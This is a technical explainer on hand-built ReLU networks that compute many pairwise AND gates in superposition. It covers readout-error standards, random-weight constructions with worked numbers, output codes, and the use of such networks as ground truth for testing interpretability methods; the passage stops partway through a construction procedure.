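# Hand-built networks that compute Boolean functions in superposition, and their use as ground truth

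## The task, and what counts as computing a gate

A hand-built network that computes in superposition is a small neural network that evaluates more logical gates than it has neurons, using weights that a researcher sets directly instead of training. Most of the gates are ANDs of two yes-or-no inputs. The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research into which algorithms trained networks run. The task first appeared in a January 2024 post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) turned part of that post into theorems, and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) developed a second family of constructions.

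Hand-built networks are also useful for testing interpretability methods. Several of these methods split a trained network into many small pieces, of which only a few matter on any one input. Nobody knows the true pieces of a trained network, so the results can't be checked directly. The usual substitute is to run only the pieces the method picks out and see whether the network still behaves as before. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which decomposes a whole language model, treats this check as necessary but not sufficient, since a wrong set of pieces might still give the right outputs. When a person has chosen the weights, the true pieces are known and can be compared with the ones the method finds. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore tried its method on toy models with known mechanisms before proposing it for larger networks.

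### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A layer of width d consists of d neurons that all read the same input vector x:

a(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

W holds the weights, b holds the d biases, and a(x) holds the d outputs, or activations. The ReLU is essential because without it a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map, which cannot compute an AND.

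A feature is a yes-or-no property of the input, written as a bit that is 1 when the property is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a floppy ear in a picture and a word that refers to a particular famous person. Most features are absent from most inputs. The sparsity s is the largest number of features that are 1 on any one input, and everything that follows assumes s is far smaller than the number of features, m.

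Networks seem to represent many features as directions. Each feature k has a vector φ_k, and the activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the features that are present. A later part of the network recovers feature k by taking a weighted sum of the activations, called a readout. If the number of features m is at most the number of dimensions d, the directions can all be perpendicular and every readout can be exact. If m is greater than d, some directions must overlap, and the network stores its features in superposition.

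*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates the drawback of superposition with three unit vectors in a plane, one per feature, placed 120 degrees apart so that each pair has dot product −1/2. When only the first feature is present, the readouts along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two −1/2 values are interference, the part of a readout that comes from features other than the one being read, and a ReLU on each readout removes them. When all three features are present, the vectors sum to zero, which is also the code for no features, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. Sparsity makes the scheme workable because it excludes inputs with many features present or makes them rare. More dimensions also help because, for a fixed small overlap, the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into d dimensions grows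 exponentially with d.

### One neuron per gate

For two bits there is an exact AND that uses a single neuron:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The sum x₁ + x₂ is 0, 1 or 2. Subtracting 1 gives −1, 0 or 1, and the ReLU turns this into 0, 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues call this the naive implementation. It is easy to interpret because each neuron computes one AND gate, and its two nonzero weights show which inputs the gate uses.

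This approach also needs a neuron for every pair of features, so a thousand features require 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 neurons. If at most four features are present, at most six pairs are, and at least 499,494 neurons output 0. Because so few gates are active at once, the constructions in superposition can let gates share neurons. In the simplest one, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, and each gate's value comes from an average over several neurons.

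Much of the work focuses on ANDs because other gates can be built from them with weighted sums. The OR of two bits is x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ ∧ x₂), where ∧ stands for AND. The exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ ∧ x₂). Larger Boolean functions are weighted sums of ANDs with more inputs, though the number of terms can grow exponentially.

### Storing features and computing new ones

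The main experiment of Elhage and colleagues tests storage. A network compresses a sparse vector into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it. Computation must produce something that the compressed vector did not already contain. A vector that preserves 1,000 sparse bits does not necessarily contain a readable value for each of their 499,500 pairwise ANDs.

Adler and Shavit showed that computing gates can take far more neurons than storing bits takes dimensions. For a fixed sparsity and error, storing m' sparse bits, each with its own readout, takes a number of dimensions proportional to log m'. Computing a freely chosen list of m' gates takes at least on the order of √(m' log m') neurons, and their construction comes within a factor of √(log m') of this bound.

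Their lower bound for the case without errors is a counting argument. If a fixed architecture must be able to produce any ordered list of gates by changing only its parameters, then different lists need different parameter settings, and the parameters must hold enough bits to distinguish the lists. For example, the 499,500 pairs from before can be output in 499,500! different orders, and specifying one order takes about 8.7 million bits. At eight bits per parameter, that requires about 1.1 million parameters, enough to fill a square matrix a little over 1,000 neurons wide. In general, the minimum number of bits is proportional to m' log m'. The bound on neurons follows if the network has a fixed number of square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter.

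Shi and colleagues point out that the bound applies to an architecture that can realise every list in the family, and that one particular function may need a much smaller network. Computing all pairs in a fixed order is one such function. It leaves no list to specify, so a layer for all pairs can be narrower than the bound for chosen lists without contradicting it.

### What a builder has to settle first

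"Computing ANDs in superposition" therefore names several tasks, and widths from different papers are comparable only when the tasks match.

One choice in defining the task is which gates the network must compute. In the universal AND task, it computes the AND of every pair of m features. Other tasks require only m' chosen pairs, or a layered circuit in which the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Computing all pairs at every layer scales poorly, because the 499,500 outputs from 1,000 features would form about 125 billion pairs. A deep network therefore has to compute chosen lists of gates. Its features must also stay sparse at every layer, which depends on the circuit as well as the input.

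The form of the inputs matters just as much. In the easy version, each feature has its own input coordinate and only the neurons are scarce. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the universal AND task in this version and identifies the nonlinear activations as the bottleneck. In the harder version, the input features are already in superposition, so each neuron receives interference along with its signal. Adler and Shavit require both the inputs and the outputs to be in superposition, because both are in superposition for a layer in the middle of a network.

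Results also differ in how they measure a network's size. Some count neurons, others parameters or bits, and most leave something out. For example, a layer that makes 499,500 gates readable has 499,500 readout vectors, each with d entries, and the neuron count ignores them. The January 2024 post justifies this omission on the grounds that no real network contains such a large readout layer, and that later components would read only the few gates they need. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the dimensions of the vector that stores the input features, and leaves out the threshold unit it gives each gate. In its setting, the sum for an AND would be 0, 1 or 2 without noise, and the unit only has to decide whether the noisy value is above or below a threshold between 1 and 2. The paper also distinguishes an expected number of wrong gates that tends to zero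 from a high probability that every gate is right, a difference that changes the required width.

| Construction or analysis | Gates | Inputs | What counts as success | Resource counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, one layer | all pairs | separate coordinates, or in superposition | readout within ε on every sparse input | neurons |
| Hänni and colleagues, many layers | layered circuit | in superposition | readout within ε on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs | neurons and depth |
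| Adler and Shavit | chosen ordered list | in superposition | exact bits after thresholding | neurons, parameters and bits |
| Li and colleagues | all pairs, among other families | in superposition | correct threshold decisions | dimensions of the stored vector |

### Three standards of readout

Hänni and colleagues define three standards for whether a layer has computed a gate. Each applies equally to an input feature and to a gate's output.

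A feature f is linearly separable in the activations a(x) if some weight vector r makes r·a(x) larger on every input where f is 1 than on any input where f is 0. Only the order of these values matters, so the gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small.

Readout within ε asks for actual numbers. Features f₁, …, f_m meet this standard if each has a weight vector r_k, with a constant term allowed, such that

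|r_k · a(x) − f_k(x)| < ε for every input x.

The readout error ε is thus the worst case over all inputs. For any ε up to 1/2, the standard implies separability, and rounding the readout at 1/2 gives the exact bit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) uses the same definition to study trained codes.

The last standard follows the toy models of Elhage and colleagues and applies a ReLU to the readouts. It requires the expected length of the error vector F(x) − ReLU(R a(x)) to be below ε, where R is the matrix of readout vectors and F(x) is the vector of true bits. Unlike the other two standards, it allows the ReLU to remove negative interference, but the readout then needs one neuron per feature. Because the standard bounds only the average error, errors can still be large on rare inputs.

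A code can have a small average error and still lose the information needed to compute an AND. Shi and colleagues describe a code that stores two features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It is right unless both features are present. If each is present independently with probability 0.01, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the expected error is about 0.00014, which is excellent by the averaged standard. But the AND equals 1 only when both features are present, and h is then 0, just as it is when neither is present, so no later layer, however wide, can compute the AND from h.

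Separability has a different flaw, since it would count the ANDs as computed before the network has done anything. On raw bits, x₁ + x₂ is 2 when both are present and at most 1 otherwise, so the AND is already separable in the input. The January 2024 post answers this objection by appealing to accuracy. The best linear readout of the AND is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4, which is wrong by 1/4 on all four inputs. No linear readout g has a smaller maximum error, because g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) is always 0, whereas the same combination is 1 for the true AND. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error is 1/4 or more.

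Rounding recovers the right bit from a readout with an error of 1/4, but that error is too large if a later neuron uses the readout directly. Suppose the neuron needs the sum (x₁ ∧ x₂) + (x₃ ∧ x₄). Adding the two linear readouts gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 1/2, which doesn't depend on how the bits are paired. The result is 1/2 both when only x₁ and x₂ are present, where the true sum is 1, and when only x₁ and x₃ are present, where the true sum is 0. XOR has the same problem, since putting the linear readout into x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ ∧ x₂) gives 1/2 for every input. Pushing the error below 1/4 requires a nonlinearity, and adding up many gates at once requires a small ε.

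A second objection, which the post partly concedes, is that whether a gate has been computed depends on which readouts are allowed. A readout with a ReLU can extract x₁ ∧ x₂ from the raw bits, as the one-neuron gate does, and a powerful enough readout could extract from a deterministic network's input everything the network will ever compute. A linear readout is a reasonable convention because the next layer begins with a weighted sum, and the post claims little more than this.

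The definition of computing a gate uses the worst case over inputs, whereas training normally minimises an average squared error. The post argues that the two can favour quite different networks. Suppose one gate out of 499,500 is on. An output of all zeros, which computes nothing, has a total squared error of 1. An output that misses every gate by 0.01 has a total squared error of about 50, yet it leaves no doubt about which gate is on. The worst case is therefore the better measure for judging a construction, but it is harder to train on because a pass-or-fail tolerance gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

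### The square, and why readout within ε composes

The argument for requiring readout within ε, rather than only separability, is that the outputs of one gate should be usable as the inputs of another. Hänni and colleagues support it with a counterexample. The inputs are all points (x₁, x₂) of the square with coordinates between −1 and 1. Feature f₁ is true when x₁ > 0, and f₂ when x₂ > 0. Both are separable, since each coordinate serves as its own readout. They argue in a proof sketch that no single ReLU layer, of any width, makes f₁ ∧ f₂ separable, because inputs with opposite answers can lie arbitrarily close together, while a layer with finite weights can change its output only at a limited rate.

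As printed, the example fails. Three neurons are enough:

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = min(x₁, x₂)

The first two terms pass x₁ through the layer unchanged, by the identity t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), a standard device also used in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026). The third term subtracts any excess of x₁ over x₂, which leaves the smaller coordinate. The smaller coordinate is positive exactly when both are, so this weighted sum separates the AND. The larger coordinate separates the OR. One hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers, a routine step in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026).

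The argument about rates of change does rule out readout within ε. The AND is 1 at (0.5, 0.001) and 0 at (0.5, −0.001), so a readout within ε must fall by more than 1 − 2ε over a distance of 0.002. For ε below 1/2, the required slope grows without limit as the two points get closer together. A network with finite weights and any finite number of layers has a maximum slope, so it cannot meet this requirement.

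The original claim, which Shi and colleagues repeat in their survey, becomes true after a small change to the example. Let f₂ be true when x₂ ≥ 0, so that it is now true on its boundary line, and leave f₁ unchanged. Both features remain separable. Suppose some weighted sum g of a layer's outputs separated the AND. For any small positive δ, the AND is false at (1, −δ) and true at (δ, 1), so g(1, −δ) < g(δ, 1). As δ shrinks to 0, continuity gives g(1, 0) ≤ g(0, 1). But the AND is true at (1, 0) and false at (0, 1), which requires g(0, 1) < g(1, 0), a contradiction. A mirror-image argument shows that the OR is not separable either. The proof uses only the continuity of g, so it covers ReLU networks of every width and depth.

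This fact is delicate, though, because it depends entirely on inputs that sit exactly on a boundary. If we remove a thin band around each boundary, so that every coordinate t is at least δ away from 0, two neurons per feature recover the exact bit as (ReLU(t + δ) − ReLU(t − δ)) / 2δ. The sum of two such bits separates the AND, and a second layer computes it exactly. Separability is a weak criterion in practice because it does not constrain δ. A narrower band means larger weights, which amplify any noise in t more.

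Requiring each readout to be within ε of its bit builds a gap between the values for 0 and 1 into the definition, and composition then has a short proof. Let u = r₁·a(x) + r₂·a(x) be the sum of two readouts that are within ε of the bits f₁ and f₂. Then u is within 2ε of f₁ + f₂. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the neuron ReLU(u − 1) is within 2ε of ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is the exact AND. Adding a second neuron, ReLU(u), gives the OR, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1) clips u to the range from 0 to 1 and is therefore within 2ε of the exact OR. Hänni and colleagues state this theorem for a two-neuron layer without specifying the size of the new error. The readout in their proof sketch adds the two neurons and subtracts 3/4, which gives roughly −3/4 where the AND should be 0, but the same statement can be proved using the two neurons above.

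This composition saves no neurons, since it still uses one for each gate, and its error bound doubles at each layer. Starting from ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 0.32 after five layers and 0.64 after six. Once it exceeds 1/2, rounding is no longer guaranteed to return the right bit.

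## Building one layer that computes every pairwise AND

The universal AND construction of the January 2024 post connects neurons to features at random, and Hänni and colleagues prove that it works for large m when each feature has its own input coordinate. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each neuron and each feature, set the weight to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set every bias to −1.
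3. To read the AND of two features, average the activations of all the neurons that have weight 1 on both.

Each neuron counts how many of the features it reads are present, subtracts 1, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. A neuron that reads features 3, 17 and 40 outputs 1 when exactly two of them are present, so its output alone does not reveal which two. But most neurons that read both 3 and 17 do not read 40. When 3 and 17 are present, every neuron that reads both outputs at least 1. When only 17 and 40 are present, the only neurons in this group that output anything are the few that also read 40. The group's average output is therefore close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second.

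### Where the readout error comes from

Take one neuron from the group that reads both features of a pair, x₁ and x₂, and let B be the number of other present features that it also reads. Its activation is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + B − 1).

Since B is never negative, the activation is never below the true AND, and neither is the average. Every error is an overestimate, and its mean size depends on how many of the two inputs are on:

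- With both on, the activation is 1 + B. Up to s − 2 other features are present, and the neuron reads each with probability p, so the mean error is at most (s − 2)p.
- With one on, the activation is B, and the mean error is at most (s − 1)p.
- With neither on, the activation is positive only if the neuron reads at least two other present features. For small sp the mean error is about s(s − 1)p²/2.

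A small p keeps all three errors small, but each pair of features also needs some neurons that read both. On average dp² neurons do, and the chance that none do is about exp(−dp²). *Computation in Superposition*, a set of mathematical notes on the construction, derives from this that p must exceed √(2 log m / d). At that value, the expected number of pairs with no neuron in common is one half. The notes use natural logarithms, as do the figures below unless they state another base.

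Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m neurons. The largest of the three errors is then about s·log²m/√d, so an error of ε requires a width of about s²·log⁴m/ε². They state a larger width in their theorem, log⁸m/ε² for fixed s, because they use the looser bound log⁴m/√d instead of log²m/√d in the last step of the proof. Both widths grow more slowly than any positive power of m, while the number of gates grows as m².

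Even log⁴m is more than the construction needs when ε is fixed. If p = ε/(2s), each other present feature adds ε/(2s) to the error on average. By a Chernoff bound, all these contributions stay below twice their mean if dp³, the average number of neurons reading any given three features, is a large enough multiple of log m. A width of order s³·log m/ε³ is therefore enough.

### One thousand features, ten thousand neurons

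These formulas don't show whether the construction works at a practical size. With m = 1,000 features, d = 10,000 neurons, p = 0.05 and s = 3, each neuron reads about 50 features and so takes part in roughly 1,250 gates. Each of the 499,500 pairs has 25 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the chance that at least one pair has none is about seven in a million.

The layer has about 50 gates per neuron, so it computes in superposition. It has ten times as many neurons as input features, so its activation space could hold all 1,000 features in perpendicular directions, but not all the gates.

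When an input has three features on, three pairs have both inputs on, 2,991 have one on, and 496,506 have neither. About 72 neurons fire, roughly 25 for each true pair, and one or two of these neurons read all three features and output 2. The mean readout is 1.05 for pairs with both inputs on, 0.10 for pairs with one on, and 0.007 for pairs with neither. Readouts for pairs with one input on have a standard deviation of about 0.06, which agrees with the variance formula in *Compressed Computation*, roughly s(1 − p)/dp.

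The guarantee has to hold for every input, so good averages are not enough. Suppose features 1 and 3 are on and feature 2 is off. The readout for the pair (1, 2) is then the fraction of that pair's neurons that also read feature 3. This fraction averages 5%, but there are about 499 million ways to combine a pair with a third feature, and by chance some of the overlaps are much larger. If every pair had exactly 25 neurons, the worst overlap would be 11 or 12 of them, giving a readout of 0.44 or 0.48.

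The real figure is worse because the groups vary in size and small groups produce extreme fractions. The smallest have five or six neurons. Allowing for the variation in size, nearly 60 of the 499 million combinations should reach 0.5, and about two should reach 0.6. With s = 3, another present feature can add its own overlap to the same readout. In a typical draw of the weights, several pairs then have a readout of 1 or more on some input where only one of the two features is on. That is as high as the readout of a true AND, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

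Such inputs are rare. For a pair with one input on, the chance of a readout of at least 0.5 is about 15 in a million. Across 2,991 pairs, that gives an average of about 0.045 wrong gates per random input, so at most about one input in twenty has any wrong gate. The network is fairly reliable on random inputs, but it fails the worst-case standard completely.

The theorem's values of p and d do not help at this size. For m = 1,000 and d = 10,000, p = log²m/√d is 0.48, so each neuron reads almost half of all the features. The mean readouts become 1.48, 0.95 and 0.57 for two, one and no inputs on. With base-2 logarithms, p would be 0.99. For ε = 0.1, the width log⁸m/ε² is about 520 million neurons, or more than a thousand per gate. With natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, the formula gives less than one neuron per gate only above about 390,000 features. Shi and colleagues make a similar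 point using base-2 logarithms, with which log⁸m alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

*Computation in Superposition* also uses figures from a small language model that Anthropic studied: about 4,000 features, 10 to 20 of them present at once, and 500 neurons. Here p has to be well below 0.05 to 0.1 to limit interference, but above 0.18 for every pair to share a neuron. At p = 0.03, only 36% of the pairs share one.

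### Cancelling the average error

Part of the error in the example is systematic, and a better readout removes it. *Compressed Computation* sorts the neurons into four classes according to their weights on the two features of a pair. In the 0/1 layer, the classes are the neurons that read both features, only the first, only the second, or neither. Average the activations within each class, then compute

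(both) − (first only) − (second only) + (neither).

If the second feature is off, a neuron's weight on it doesn't affect the neuron's activation. The "both" class then has the same mean as "first only", and "second only" has the same mean as "neither", so the total averages zero. The total also averages zero if the first feature is off. If both are on, the total averages (1 − p)^r, where r is the number of other features that are on. In the example, this is 0.95.

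The mean error of 0.10 disappears without adding neurons, because the other three classes already exist and contain many more than 25 neurons. The random overlaps within the "both" class remain, so the worst-case error is still large.

*Compressed Computation* introduced the four classes to explain networks trained on this task, whose weights are dense and take roughly two values, one positive and one negative. Its example, which leaves out all other features, uses weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.05. When both features are on, neurons with two positive weights output 0.25 and the other three classes output 0. When only the first feature is on, the two classes with a positive weight on it each output 0.15, and these outputs cancel. When neither is on, all four classes output 0.05, and these outputs also cancel. Multiplying the total by 4 gives the exact AND.

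### Random weights, read by their signs

The same cancellation works with random weights. In another theorem, Hänni and colleagues draw every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and set every bias to 0. To read the AND of two inputs, they add the activations of the neurons whose weights from those inputs have the same sign, subtract the activations of the neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and rescale the result. They state that this readout is within ε of the AND at a width of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

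If the second feature is off, its weight w₂ is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect the neuron's activation. The sign of w₂ still affects whether the readout adds or subtracts that activation. Because this sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of everything the activation depends on, each neuron's contribution averages zero, however many other features are on. By symmetry, the same is true when the first feature is off.

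When both features are on, the sign of w₂ does affect the activation, and the cancellation is no longer complete. Let the two weights have sizes a and b, and let z be the total contribution of the other present features. The four combinations of signs are equally likely, and their contributions add up to

ReLU(z + a + b) + ReLU(z − a − b) − ReLU(z + a − b) − ReLU(z − a + b).

This sum would be zero without the ReLUs. It is never negative because the ReLU is convex and the inputs to the two added terms are further apart than the inputs to the two subtracted terms, with the same midpoint z. For a = b = 1 and z = 0, the sum is 2 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 2. For z = 5 it is 7 + 3 − 5 − 5 = 0, and for z = −5 all four terms are 0.

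The signal thus comes only from neurons that the other features leave near the corner of the ReLU. Since the typical size of z grows as √s, the share of such neurons shrinks as 1/√s, so the readout must be scaled up in proportion to √s, which also scales up the noise. Hänni and colleagues note that the product of the two weights would work as well as the product of their signs, since the readout's essential property is that it changes sign when either weight does.

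The table compares the two constructions for m = 1,000, d = 10,000 and inputs with exactly three features on. The figures are means and standard deviations over draws of the weights.

| Inputs of the pair that are on | Pairs per input | 0/1 weights, p = 0.05, plain average | Gaussian weights, sign readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 3 | 1.05 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.07 |
| one | 2,991 | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.07 |
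| neither | 496,506 | 0.007 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.07 |

The Gaussian layer looks slightly noisier than the 0/1 layer but is far more reliable. Its readouts sum over all 10,000 neurons instead of about 25, so their errors closely follow a bell curve and large ones are extremely rare. A random input has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of putting any gate's readout on the wrong side of 0.5, compared with nearly one in twenty for the 0/1 layer. Over all inputs with three features on, the worst error should be no more than about 0.56, which still narrowly fails the standard for any ε up to 1/2. *Compressed Computation* also finds its dense weights more efficient than sparse ones when few features are present, with a readout variance of order s²/d.

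The size of the signal depends on how many features are present. A readout scaled for three features gives about 1.39 for a true AND when only two are present. The detailed version of the theorem therefore assumes that all input vectors have nearly the same length. When the number of present features varies, Hänni and colleagues add a small network that equalises the lengths, which raises the depth from one layer to three.

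The Gaussian result also means that an AND can be read from a layer even if nobody built a gate for it there, so a readable AND is not enough to show that the mechanism was planted.

### ANDs of more than two inputs

For an AND of n features, the 0/1 construction needs two changes. The bias becomes −(n − 1), so a neuron fires only when at least n of its features are present, and the readout averages the neurons that read all n features of the gate.

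The required width rises steeply with n. On average dpⁿ neurons read all n features, so p cannot be much smaller than d^(−1/n), and Hänni and colleagues set it to log²m/d^(1/n). The main error occurs when n − 1 of the inputs are on and some other feature that is on has the same effect as the missing one. The mean error is at most (s − n + 1)p, or roughly s·log²m/d^(1/n), so keeping it to ε requires a width of about (s·log²m/ε)ⁿ.

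The lemma gives a smaller width, n/ε² up to logarithmic factors, but the proof sketch shows only that the errors tend to zero. The two formulas depend on ε in the same way when n = 2. For n = 3, halving the error takes eight times the width according to the error estimate and four times according to the lemma. At p = 0.05, giving every triple of 1,000 features 25 neurons takes 200,000 neurons, far fewer than the 166 million triples.

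*Computation in Superposition* describes a way to read three-way ANDs from the original pairwise layer. The method adds the averages for the three pairs and subtracts the average over the neurons that read all three features. Apart from interference, the result is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 when all three features are on, 1 − 1 = 0 when two are on, and 0 when fewer are on. For every triple, at least one neuron must read all three features. In the 10,000-neuron example, a triple has 1.25 such neurons on average, and 29% of triples have none.

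With zero biases, the sign readout does not extend to three features, because the product of three signs gives an average of zero even when all three features are on. A neuron's output, ReLU(t), equals (t + |t|)/2, and both parts cancel. Reversing every weight of the neuron leaves |t| unchanged but reverses the product of the three signs, so the |t| part cancels. Each term of the linear part involves at most one of the three weights, so the signs of at least two others average it to zero. A nonzero bias breaks the symmetry and restores a signal.

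Weighted sums of ANDs can express any Boolean function, so Hänni and colleagues can compute any sparse circuit of depth L in a single layer by placing side by side layers that compute ANDs with different numbers of inputs. However, a gate at depth L can depend on 2^L inputs, so they need 2^L − 1 of these layers, and the total width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

### Inputs in superposition

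So far each input feature has had its own coordinate. When the inputs are in superposition, the layer receives only h, the sum of the directions φ_k of the features that are present, and the dot product φ_k·h estimates bit k. Hänni and colleagues build this estimate into the weights by making each neuron's weight vector the sum of the directions of the features it reads. The layer then behaves like the 0/1 layer, but with estimated bits as its inputs.

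For random unit directions in d dimensions, the estimate for an absent feature is off by about √(s/d). One such error is harmless, but a neuron reads about mp features, nearly all absent, and their errors add up to noise with a standard deviation of about √(smp/d). If the example's 1,000 features are stored in 500 dimensions and the layer still has 10,000 neurons, the noise in each neuron has a standard deviation of about 0.55. When one input of a pair is on, most of the pair's neurons would have a pre-activation of exactly zero without the noise. The ReLU removes the negative noise and passes the positive noise, so the mean readout rises from 0.10 to about 0.30.

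Keeping this noise small requires smp to be well below d. Since p has to be at least about 1/√d, the number of features m can grow only as d^(3/2), so the width d has to grow as m^(2/3). The abstract of *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives this rate, but the paper's theorem gives a smaller width, √m/ε² up to logarithmic factors, which Shi and colleagues repeat. The proof sketch attributes the smaller width to careful tracking of the error terms but doesn't show the steps, and the noise estimate above does not support it for 0/1 weights.

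Gaussian weights do allow a width of √m. A neuron with Gaussian weights on h does not recover individual bits, so absent features add no noise to it, and the small overlaps between directions only slightly disturb the cancellation of signs. Hänni and colleagues state as a corollary that, for inputs with exactly s features on, m can be any fixed power of d and the error is still of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. A width of √m corresponds to m = d², well within this range.

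The network has to be larger partly because gates share neurons. Li and colleagues give every gate its own threshold unit and find that random codes and random inputs need only between 2s·log m and 16s·log m dimensions when s grows far more slowly than m. The constant depends on the bias and on which of their two error criteria the code must meet.

With 0/1 weights, a layer can compute only some of the pairwise ANDs once there are more than d^(3/2) features. Each neuron can read at most about d features before noise overwhelms the signal, so p must be below d/m, and most pairs then share no neuron. *Computation in Superposition* concludes that a layer with d inputs and d neurons can still compute about d² chosen ANDs. Because random overlaps no longer provide the shared neurons, the builder has to assign each chosen gate a set of neurons, called its output code, and send both of the gate's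 inputs to them.

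## Building a chosen list of gates

The simplest example of output codes is a six-neuron network that recognises athletes' names. It receives one of eight first names and one of eight last names, and each name has its own input coordinate. The network has to accept the eight valid pairs, such as Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, and reject the other 56 combinations, such as Peyton Ruth.

The weights follow from labeling the pairs with the binary numbers from 000 to 111 and assigning two neurons to each digit position. One neuron is connected to both names of every pair with a 0 in that position, and the other to both names of every pair with a 1 there. Each connection has weight 1 and each neuron has bias −1, so a neuron outputs 1 if it is connected to both names in the input and 0 otherwise. An output unit adds the six activations and accepts the input if the total is above 2.5.

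A valid pair activates three neurons, one for each digit of its label, and scores 3. A first name from one pair and a last name from another activate only the neurons that the two pairs share. The labels of two pairs differ in at least one digit, so the pairs share at most two neurons and an invalid name scores at most 2. Peyton Ruth scores 2 and is nearly accepted, while Babe Jordan scores 0.

With 64 pairs, the labels need six binary digits, so the network needs 12 neurons and a threshold of 5.5. In general, it needs two neurons per digit, or 2·log₂N neurons for N pairs. Four pairs need four neurons, the same as one per pair, and larger lists save more. The lower bound for chosen lists assumes square weight matrices, so it doesn't apply to these 12 neurons, which read 128 separate input coordinates.

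Such heavily overlapping codes leave little room for error. A readout for the gate "Babe and Ruth" can add up that pair's three neurons. The sum is 3 when both names are present and from 0 to 2 otherwise. The best linear readout, (sum − 1)/3, is off by up to 1/3. With 64 pairs, the best readout is off by up to 5/12, and every further digit brings the error closer to 1/2, where rounding stops working.

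### Two neurons for the same task

The athlete task also has a solution with only two neurons, for any number of pairs. Each first name gets a different whole number as its score, and the matching last name gets the negative of that number. For example, Babe gets +1 and Ruth gets −1, while Peyton gets +2 and Manning gets −2. The two neurons compute ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), where t is the sum of the two scores in the input.

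For a valid pair, the scores cancel and both neurons output 0. For an invalid pair, |t| is at least 1, and exactly one neuron outputs |t|. Peyton Ruth, for example, gives t = 2 − 1 = 1. The network accepts the input if the two outputs add up to less than 1/2. This works as long as no name belongs to two pairs and the weights are precise enough to keep the scores distinct. A six-neuron network trained on the task used both mechanisms. Some of its neurons pushed the output toward accepting valid pairs, and others formed couples that pushed it toward rejecting invalid ones.

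The two-neuron network has no superposition because it never computes the individual gates. Every valid pair produces the same activations, 0 and 0, so later layers cannot distinguish Babe Ruth from Peyton Manning. The task was only to determine whether any of the eight ANDs was true. A builder who wants a network that contains many known gates has to require a separate readout for each one, which rules out this shortcut.

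### Compressing and decompressing the inputs

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) gives a small example of a layer that computes x₃ ∧ x₆, x₂ ∧ x₄ and x₇ ∧ x₉ as separate outputs. For the gate x₃ ∧ x₆, columns 3 and 6 of the weight matrix are identical, with a 1 in rows 4 and 10 and 0 everywhere else. Neurons 4 and 10 therefore both compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), and together form the gate's output code. The paper also reports codes of this kind in small trained networks.

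The example gives each input its own coordinate. Adler and Shavit's general construction has to work when the inputs are in superposition. It uses matrices to describe how the inputs are stored and recovered.

Let y be the list of m true bits, and assume for now that at most two of them are 1. The compression matrix C has d rows and m columns. Each entry is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so each feature's column marks a random set of about dp neurons. The layer receives x = Cy, the sum of the columns of the features that are present.

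The decompression matrix D has m rows and d columns. Its row i averages x over the neurons that column i of C marks, so Dx is a list of m estimated bits. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the product DC, whose entry in row i and column j is the fraction of feature i's neurons that feature j also uses. The diagonal entries are 1. The off-diagonal entries, which would be 0 if no two features shared a neuron, cause all the noise in the estimates.

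Adler and Shavit take d of order √m·log m and p of order (log m)/d. Each feature then has about log m neurons, two features rarely share more than a few of them, and the off-diagonal entries are of order 1/log m. The estimate is at least 1 for a present feature and close to 0 for an absent one, so a threshold at 1/2 would recover every bit.

Applying that threshold directly would take m neurons, one for each estimate, which defeats the purpose. The network has to leave the estimates uncorrected and pass them straight on to the next matrix. The difficulty already appears in a task with no logic in it, copying the m bits into a new order. If the matrix P describes the reordering, the single square matrix CPD does the job approximately:

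CPD·x = CPy + CP(DC − I)y

Here I is the identity matrix, CPy is the correct answer in compressed form, and the other term is noise. Each neuron collects noise from all the features it reads. The proofs mostly consist of bounding this total noise, both for ANDs and for reordering.

### Each input in one gate

The construction is easiest to follow when no feature enters more than one gate, so that m' gates use at most 2m' features. The builder proceeds as follows:

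1. Draw a random output code for every gate, with each neuron included with probability p.
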